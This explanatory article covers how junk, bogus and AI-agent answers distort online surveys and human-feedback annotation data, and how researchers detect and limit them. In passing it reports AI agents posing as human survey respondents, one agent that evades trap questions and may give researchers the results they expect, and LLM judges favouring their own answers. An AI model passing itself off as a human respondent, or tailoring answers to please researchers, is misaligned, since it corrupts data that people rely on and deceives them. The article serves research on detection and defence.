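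*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, July 2026) tested ways to detect and discourage LLM use among 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. The researchers recorded what participants copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who both copied questions and pasted in long passages, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. About two in five MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

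The researchers asked another 50 Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, and flagged none of them. They had flagged only 4 of 50 without the promise, so the difference could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk appeared to reduce LLM use, but it didn't necessarily get people to think for themselves, since 29% of participants then gave useless replies, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

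In February 2026 Xu and Malkin also tested three commercial agents that can operate a web browser. Google's agent completed none of its 90 attempts. Anthropic's completed about half of its attempts at the ordinary survey, but none of its 30 attempts when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's completed 7 of 30 when the survey made that request, and disclosed that it was an AI in nearly every survey it finished. A request not to use AI is easy to add and stops some ordinary agents, though it wouldn't stop one like Westwood's.

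| Study | Funder | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Prolific | Responses that Prolific's tool flagged as non-human | Under 1% in twelve samples, 11% to 16% on MTurk |
| Zhang and colleagues | None named in the abstract | People or agents that failed AI tests | 6% to 41% online, 2.4% of people in person |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Foundations and a state health fund | Submissions in which ChatGPT helped with an answer | 1% on Prolific |
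| Xu and Malkin | None named | Participants with suspicious pasting, or who admitted using AI | 8% on Prolific, 84% on MTurk |

The studies count different things, so their results shouldn't be averaged. They all show that the choice of platform matters a great deal and that MTurk has serious problems. None of them covers late 2026, when agents are cheaper and more capable. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

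### Why rare traits suffer most

A few junk answers do little harm to a question about something common, but they can ruin one about something rare. If *t* is the true share of people with a trait, *j* is the share of answers that are junk, and *y* is the share of junk answers that say yes, the survey will report:

*(1 − j) × t + j × y*

Suppose 1% of people have the trait, and 3% of survey answers are junk, half of which are "yes". Honest yes answers make up 0.97% of all answers and junk ones make up 1.5%, so the survey's estimate is about 2.5%, two and a half times the true rate. Of the people who appear to have the trait, 61% gave junk answers.

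| True share | 1% junk | 3% junk | 10% junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 11.2% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Share that a survey reports when half of junk answers say yes.*

A bigger sample would make this error more misleading, because the result would look more precise. With 10,000 answers, the survey would report 2.5% with a margin of error of 0.3 points, but its estimate would still be far from the true figure.

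In 2020 an online study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. According to the Association for Psychological Science, attempts to replicate it, including one by Litman and his colleagues, revealed serious problems with the data. Even if nobody drank bleach, if 8% of the answers were junk and half of those said yes, the survey would report that 4% of people had, or about 10 million adults nationwide.

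Survey researchers, unlike forum readers, can measure how common bogus answers are with a negative control, a question about something almost nobody has done. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed for the Pew Research Center an opt-in poll of 11,114 American adults, who had signed up for surveys themselves instead of being chosen at random. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station. If 10% had said in the same survey that they drank bleach, their answers would not have been evidence that anybody did.

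Junk answers can also make unrelated traits look linked. If 1% of people really have each of two unrelated traits, and the same 3% of answers are junk, about 31% of the people who report the first trait will also report the second, compared with under 2% of everybody else. This happens because someone who says yes at random to one question will often say yes to the other. A researcher might conclude that one trait causes the other.

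Survey results for small groups are especially vulnerable to people who pretend to belong to them. Mercer reports that bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from those groups. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are junk and half of those claim to come from a group that makes up 5% of honest respondents. Nearly a quarter of the group's answers would then be junk. In an opt-in survey described by Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Another opt-in survey, from The Economist and YouGov, suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that survey "almost certainly wrong".

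A careful AI agent would cause a different kind of error. Westwood's agent never claimed to have done anything impossible, so it probably wouldn't report drinking bleach, and a question about the space station wouldn't catch it. Such an agent could still hide a real effect. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which an experiment's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of the answers were AI-assisted, which is the drop to expect if the experiment had no effect on those answers. AI could also exaggerate an effect. Westwood's agent usually guessed the purpose of an experiment correctly, and it might produce the result the researcher seemed to expect.

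### Comparing the remedies

Mercer tried three ways of removing bogus respondents from the same data. The first was to drop the 18% who said yes to at least one of four trap questions like the one about the space station. The second was CloudResearch's automated screening, which nearly half the respondents failed. The third was to ask for a name and address and keep only the 36% whom Pew could match to a national voter file.

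To compare the screening methods, Mercer looked at how many respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, which hardly anyone answering truthfully would do. Without screening, 7% did. Trap questions cut that to 1% and automated screening to 2%, but voter matching raised it to 12%. Asking for names was supposed to deter bogus respondents more than honest ones, but it did the opposite, and many honest people declined. Only 3% of those who declined said yes that often, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly somebody else.

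Removing bogus responses doesn't always make a result more accurate, either. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, although Trump had won the election. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, which had partly hidden that the sample contained too many Harris supporters.

Keystroke and paste records help catch people who copy answers from a chatbot, but they are less useful when someone retypes an answer or an agent types like a person. Text detectors don't fill this gap. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors recognised answers written entirely by AI fairly well, but did little better than chance against agents imitating particular respondents.

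One method for detecting AI agents looks at a respondent's answers together. Agents filled in too many optional questions, for example, and their answers varied too little in length. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of people, the method caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for existing detectors. If 1% of respondents are agents, it would still flag about 18 people for every agent it caught. Researchers could use the flags to decide whom to contact again, but deleting every flagged response would mostly remove honest people.

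Verified panels make it harder for one person to open many accounts. CloudResearch says its Connect panel requires a government identity document and a matching selfie. Members can still sell their accounts or use AI, as with a personhood credential. Such panels cost more per respondent than open marketplaces, but Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), argues in *The AI agent debate in online research* that they are cheaper once researchers discard bad answers. He puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on direct panels like his own and $74.43 on marketplaces.

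In address-based sampling, by contrast, the researchers choose the respondents by drawing home addresses at random and mailing invitations to them. If they drew 5,000 out of 100 million addresses, someone who controlled 100 addresses would have about a 0.5% chance of receiving even one invitation. Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune to the kind of attack he describes, and Mercer says that panels recruited offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. Pew runs a panel of that kind, but it can't prevent an invited person from asking a chatbot what to write, and people who ignore the invitation may differ from those who reply.

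Interviewing people in person removes most opportunities to use AI, as long as they put their phones away. It is slow and expensive, and Gordon argues that the samples are usually less diverse than online ones. People may also be less willing to tell an interviewer that they drink too much or have broken the law.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions | Careless yes-saying | A careful agent answers them correctly |
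| Keystroke records | Pasting from a chatbot | Someone retypes the answer, or an agent imitates typing |
| Verified panel | Most duplicate and invented accounts | A verified member uses AI or sells the account |
| Address-based sample | Fraudsters choosing to take part | Few people reply, and some of them use AI |
| In-person interview | Most AI use | High cost, smaller samples and embarrassment |

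Researchers can combine these methods. A large opt-in survey with trap questions may be enough to show which of two slogans most people prefer. To measure a rare experience, such as drinking bleach, researchers also need at least a small random sample to compare with the opt-in survey.

A survey about the patient's clinic should also not rely on volunteers. A link on her forum would attract angry patients, friends of the doctor and people using AI agents to answer it. A health regulator could instead draw 400 names at random from the clinic's appointment list and write to those patients. It could ask whether the doctor had examined them and compare their answers with the clinic's records.

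### Polls without respondents

None of these checks on respondents helps if the pollster never asked anyone. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that Wedgewood Polls admitted on 20 October 2026 that it had been fabricating survey data. Its polls had appeared in averages published by The New York Times and others, and one aggregator, Decision Desk HQ, removed 17 of them. *Synthetic everything is warping America* (Neal Rothschild, 2026) reports that another firm had confessed in August to faking results in two races.

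Wedgewood made its admission after the aggregator FiftyPlusOne examined its raw data and asked for comment. Raw data are harder to invent than a table of percentages, because thousands of answers have to be consistent with one another. But an agent like Westwood's could produce such answers, so an aggregator that doesn't know a pollster should also ask the company that supplied the respondents to confirm that it did.

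## What happens to human-feedback data when annotators use AI?

AI developers also pay large numbers of people, called annotators, to answer questions about themselves, usually which of two AI-written answers they prefer. Developers use the replies, known as human-feedback data, to train new systems. If annotators let a chatbot choose for them, the developer records the chatbot's choices as human preferences.

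### From a comparison to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare answers to the same request, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

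Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation, and an annotator sees one blunt answer and one warm answer. Her choice becomes a single data point: warm beat blunt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the formula that most commonly links such choices to scores, the Bradley-Terry model:

*probability that people prefer A to B = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]*

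If 75% of annotators choose the warm answer, training pushes the reward model's score for it about 1.1 above its score for the blunt one, because 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and exp(1.1) is about 3. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, and the language model trained on those scores becomes warmer with everyone. Lambert thinks this kind of training mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to specify. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically instead.

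Each comparison is a self-report of the annotator's preference, such as for a warmer answer, and no clinic log or payroll record can confirm it. Liu and colleagues point out that there is typically no "true label", because two annotators may legitimately prefer different answers.

### When annotators copy a chatbot

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, while a popular chatbot picks the long one 90% of the time. If 30% of annotators copy the chatbot, only 45% of the labels favour the short answer (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). The reward model then gives the long answer the higher score, even though most people prefer the short one.

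| Annotators who skip the work | Labels favouring the short answer if they click at random | If they copy the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 55% |
| 20% | 58% | 50% |
| 30% | 57% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |

Random clicking weakens the majority's preference but can't reverse it, whereas copying the old chatbot reverses it once more than a fifth of annotators do it. The developer may not notice, because it often tests a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same annotators. The new system then picks up the old chatbot's bias toward long answers. If future annotators copy the new system, they will pass that bias on again.

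### How often does it happen?

The best-known estimate, published by Veselovsky and colleagues in 2023, is that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used LLMs for jobs that involved producing text. The workers they studied were summarising text on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and both the tools and the workforce have changed a great deal since.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed LLM use. Of the same 100, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate AI outputs and 38 to produce training data, both of which are close to human feedback work.

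The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 44% of the answers. If workers used an LLM for only 1% of submissions, spread at random, a study with 100 submissions would still have a 63% chance of including at least one. The survey result is therefore consistent with either a low or a high rate of LLM use. Researchers worried about the problem were also more likely to take part, while others may have missed cases in their own data.

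Of the 44 who had noticed LLM use, 28 mentioned an AI-like writing style and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only five had used detection software. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check, but six kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

It is hard to say how much annotators' use of chatbots for writing tasks carries over to preference ratings. Writing a paragraph takes several minutes, so a chatbot saves a lot of work, but someone who wants to rush through comparisons can click at random. Companies that check whether annotators agree with each other may catch random clicks. A chatbot's choices look sensible and would often pass, so these checks can give annotators a reason to copy them. The temptation is probably greatest when the answers being compared are long or technical. Copying is also harder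 to detect in ratings because a click has no writing style, which leaves the annotator's speed as almost the only clue.

No published study seems to have directly measured how often annotators secretly use LLMs for preference ratings. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that little is known about how LLM use varies by type of task.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that openly showed annotators an AI's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 annotators to label themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs, in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw labels suggested by an LLM worked no faster than the others. In the main experiment, they took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for people without suggestions, though an extra question asking them to rate the suggestions may explain the difference.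 But they felt more confident, and they followed the suggestions often enough to change the overall pattern of labels significantly. LLMs appeared more accurate when the researchers graded them against these labels.

These annotators weren't cheating, and they failed simple comprehension checks no more often than people who saw no suggestions. An annotator who reads both answers carefully and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore shift the data too. The experiment can't show how many annotators consult a chatbot this way.

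### Who is doing the work?

A developer may also be wrong about which person made the choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on platforms that hire people to train AI, mainly Outlier, which is owned by the data company Scale AI. Outlier pays workers according to where they live, so an account registered in Europe or North America can earn much more than one registered in Kenya or India.

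A reporter posing as "Bartolome", with a Spanish phone number, met a man with a Kenyan number who offered to open an Outlier account in his name. The man used a residential proxy, a service that makes a connection appear to come from a home in Spain. He claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. The reporter stopped when Outlier's system asked for his photo ID.

Another seller took $100 for an account, demanded $50 more and never handed the account over. Some sellers are evidently scammers, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the number of working accounts. But when a reporter posing as a Romanian named "Tudor" offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, several experienced workers replied. One showed images of tasks done through an Italian account, and another said the Canadian owner of his account paid him half.

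Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. One man who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that the checks catch some people but also that one person can run many accounts.

None of this shows that the hidden workers use AI. A mathematician in Nairobi may judge a proof better than the Italian whose account he uses. The harm is clearer when a developer wants to know what Italians prefer, because it will record a Kenyan's preferences as Italian. Splitting the pay may also encourage shortcuts, since a worker who gets 40% of an advertised $35 an hour earns $14 and has a stronger reason to speed up the work with a chatbot. Proof of personhood wouldn't prevent this arrangement, since a real person can still rent out an account.

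### Scoring people when nobody knows the right answer

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect choices copied from an AI without looking at any text. It adapts peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers match those of other workers.

In their model, a worker can base an answer on two signals. One is the judgment she reaches after careful reading. The other is a cheap signal, such as an LLM's answer, which takes almost no effort to get. The requester, who pays for the work, sees only the answer she submits. But the requester can put the same questions to an LLM, and then score each worker as follows:

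1. Sort the questions by the LLM's answer, with every "yes" in one group and every "no" in another.
2. Take a question the worker answered and choose a peer who also answered it. Add a bonus of 1 if they agree.
3. Choose a different question from the same group that the peer answered. Subtract a penalty of 1 if the worker's answer to the original question matches the peer's answer to this one.
4. Repeat this many times, average the results within each group, and weight each group by its share of the questions.

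The penalty stops people from earning points with a popular answer. Someone who always clicks "yes" gets a bonus whenever the peer said yes to the same question, but loses it just as often because the peer said yes to a different question.

On a scale with several possible answers, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. For answers *h* and *l* in the group where the LLM's answer was *k*, the method computes:

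*Δ = P(h and l on the same question, given k) − P(h, given k) × P(l, given k)*

A pair counts as agreement if Δ is above zero. With yes-or-no questions, this normally just means giving the same answer.

Suppose the question is always "Is answer A better than answer B?" and the LLM says yes half the time. When the LLM says yes, careful workers also say yes 60% of the time. Two careful workers both say yes to 50% of these questions and both say no to 30%, so they agree on 80%. Their answers to two different questions from this half would match 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A careful worker with careful peers therefore scores 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28.

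Suppose a copier asks the same LLM and gets "yes" for 95% of these questions and "no" at random for the other 5%. She matches a careful peer on 59% of shared questions (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4). She also matches the peer's answers to *different* questions 59% of the time, so her score is zero. Within the group, her answer is almost always "yes" and varies only at random, so it can't be used to predict which questions the peer will say yes to. Two copiers also score zero, because they match 90.5% of the time on both the same question and different ones.

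The table shows why the sorting matters, assuming that the "no" group mirrors the "yes" group.

| Worker and peer | Score without sorting | Score after sorting by the LLM's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28 |
| Both copy the LLM | 0.905 − 0.50 = 0.405 | 0 |
| One careful, one copies | 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 | 0 |

Without sorting, copying would pay better than careful work once more than 40% of the other workers copied.

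### What the method assumes and misses

The method needs several workers per question, similar questions, and roughly similar workers. It also assumes that human judgment is the standard. If LLMs are much better than people at a task, agreement among workers that the LLM's answers don't explain may come from shared mistakes.

The requester can defeat every possible form of cheating only if their own LLM answers account for nearly everything that copied answers share with one another and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition with five LLMs and found that it generally doesn't hold, even when the requester and the copier use the same model.

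A weaker condition is enough against what Zhang and colleagues call naive cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. After accounting for the requester's LLM answers, careful workers must have more in common with each other than copiers have with each other or with careful workers. This generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers, but it can fail with a different model. In the example, suppose the copiers' model says yes to 70% of the questions in the group, and two copiers match on 95% of them. If we instead compared their answers to different questions, they would match 58% of the time, so each copier would score 0.37, more than a careful worker. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several likely models and keeping the lowest score.

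They also tried the method on 10,461 real comparisons of AI answers, after replacing some of the annotators with simulated cheats. A randomly chosen original annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. That is accurate enough for deciding whose work to look at first, but not for withholding pay. The test was limited to simulated cheats and models that are now old, such as GPT-4. Some of the original annotators may also have cheated, which would make the method look worse than it is.

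Several kinds of worker would still get the wrong score:

- Someone who copies half the time scores about 0.14 in the example, which a careful worker with difficult questions might also get.
- Someone who forms a view and then blends it with the LLM's, for instance by saying yes if either is yes, can sometimes beat an honest worker. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies impractical, but asking a chatbot for a second opinion comes close.
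- Someone who runs several accounts will agree with himself for reasons that have nothing to do with the LLM. If the method treats his accounts as peers, he may score very well.
- An honest person with unusual taste may score near zero, because the method rewards only what she shares with other people.

The last error matters most for a developer that wants to serve people with minority tastes, because it could remove the annotators that developer needs.

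### What if honest annotators have no preference to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (April 2026) that annotators who do their own work often have no settled preference. Even a perfect test for copying would not answer this objection. An annotator can be sincere about her taste and still have nothing definite to be right about, although philosophers of testimony tend to list people's own tastes among the things they are nearly always right about.

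Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on subjects they have no opinion about, and they call such answers non-attitudes. When the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times, many of the answers seemed almost random. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so describing the same odds as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices. Two people may also both have firm views but take "helpful" to mean different things, such as informative or comforting.

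Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing datasets. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers classified 44 such cases, judging 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. They chose the cases because the ratings conflicted, so these numbers don't show how common either problem is, and careless clicks could explain some of the conflicts.

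In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. Among 281 pairs of ratings for requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The paper also reports that the typical annotator was inconsistent on about 37% of similar pairs, but that figure is too high because it includes 392 pairs, more than half the total, for requests that the researchers thought deserved different scores.

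When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the more inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators therefore moved the average in one direction, which suggests that their inconsistency wasn't just random noise.

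This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered judgments are better. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied overall. A careful annotator who sees a big difference between two privacy requests would look inconsistent on this measure. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 17 requests, while using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

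Repeating questions is a more direct test. In their example, showing annotators 5% of the items twice adds only $250 to a $5,000 job. Developers can also offer an "unsure" button so that annotators don't have to invent a preference between, say, two greetings. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring annotators' self-consistency and linking bonuses to the result. However, an annotator who copies an LLM's answers could pass a consistency test, because an LLM often gives the same answer twice, and so could one who always takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

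Peer prediction doesn't solve this problem either. A person who answers at random because she has no preference scores about zero, the same as someone who copies. And if a confident tone sways most annotators the same way, the method will reward them for agreeing with each other.

### When is openly labelled AI feedback better?

Many developers now use an LLM to compare answers, and they record its use. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI comparison less than a cent. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write principles and an LLM chooses the answer that fits them better. Anyone who has the principles can criticise them, which isn't possible when an annotator secretly consults a chatbot.

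Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. For example, LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. The rule assumes that the human data really comes from humans. If annotators copy a chatbot's answers, the developer pays human rates for data with the AI's bias, and can't correct for that bias because the developer doesn't know which labels are affected or which model they came from.

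Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers, and a developer has $10,000 to find out whether most people do. It could buy 5,000 comparisons at $2 each from a workforce in which 30% copy the chatbot. It would find that 45% prefer short answers, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Or it could spend $10 per comparison on 1,000 people it supervises, and find that 60% do, with a margin of 3 points. The smaller study is less precise but gets the right answer. Buying a million AI labels would only give a more precise estimate of how often the chatbot picks short answers.

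Labelled AI feedback is therefore the better choice when annotators would otherwise submit the same AI judgments as their own. It also suits questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a response includes the five items the user asked for. It is a poor substitute for human feedback when the developer wants to know what people like or find offensive. If people have no real preference between two greetings, the developer should drop the comparison, even if an LLM scores them consistently.

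Combining human and AI feedback can work well if the developer records who contributed what. Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) openly let annotators use search engines and LLMs under strict guidelines, and discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide on. Such help is reasonable for checking facts, but Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest it would distort judgments of taste.

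*PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected judgments about privacy in a safer order. Annotators submitted their own choice and a written explanation before seeing an AI's analysis of the two answers. They could then revise their choice, for instance if they had overlooked a leaked detail. A developer that keeps both versions can see how often the AI changed people's minds, and can train on the original choices if the changes all lean the same way.
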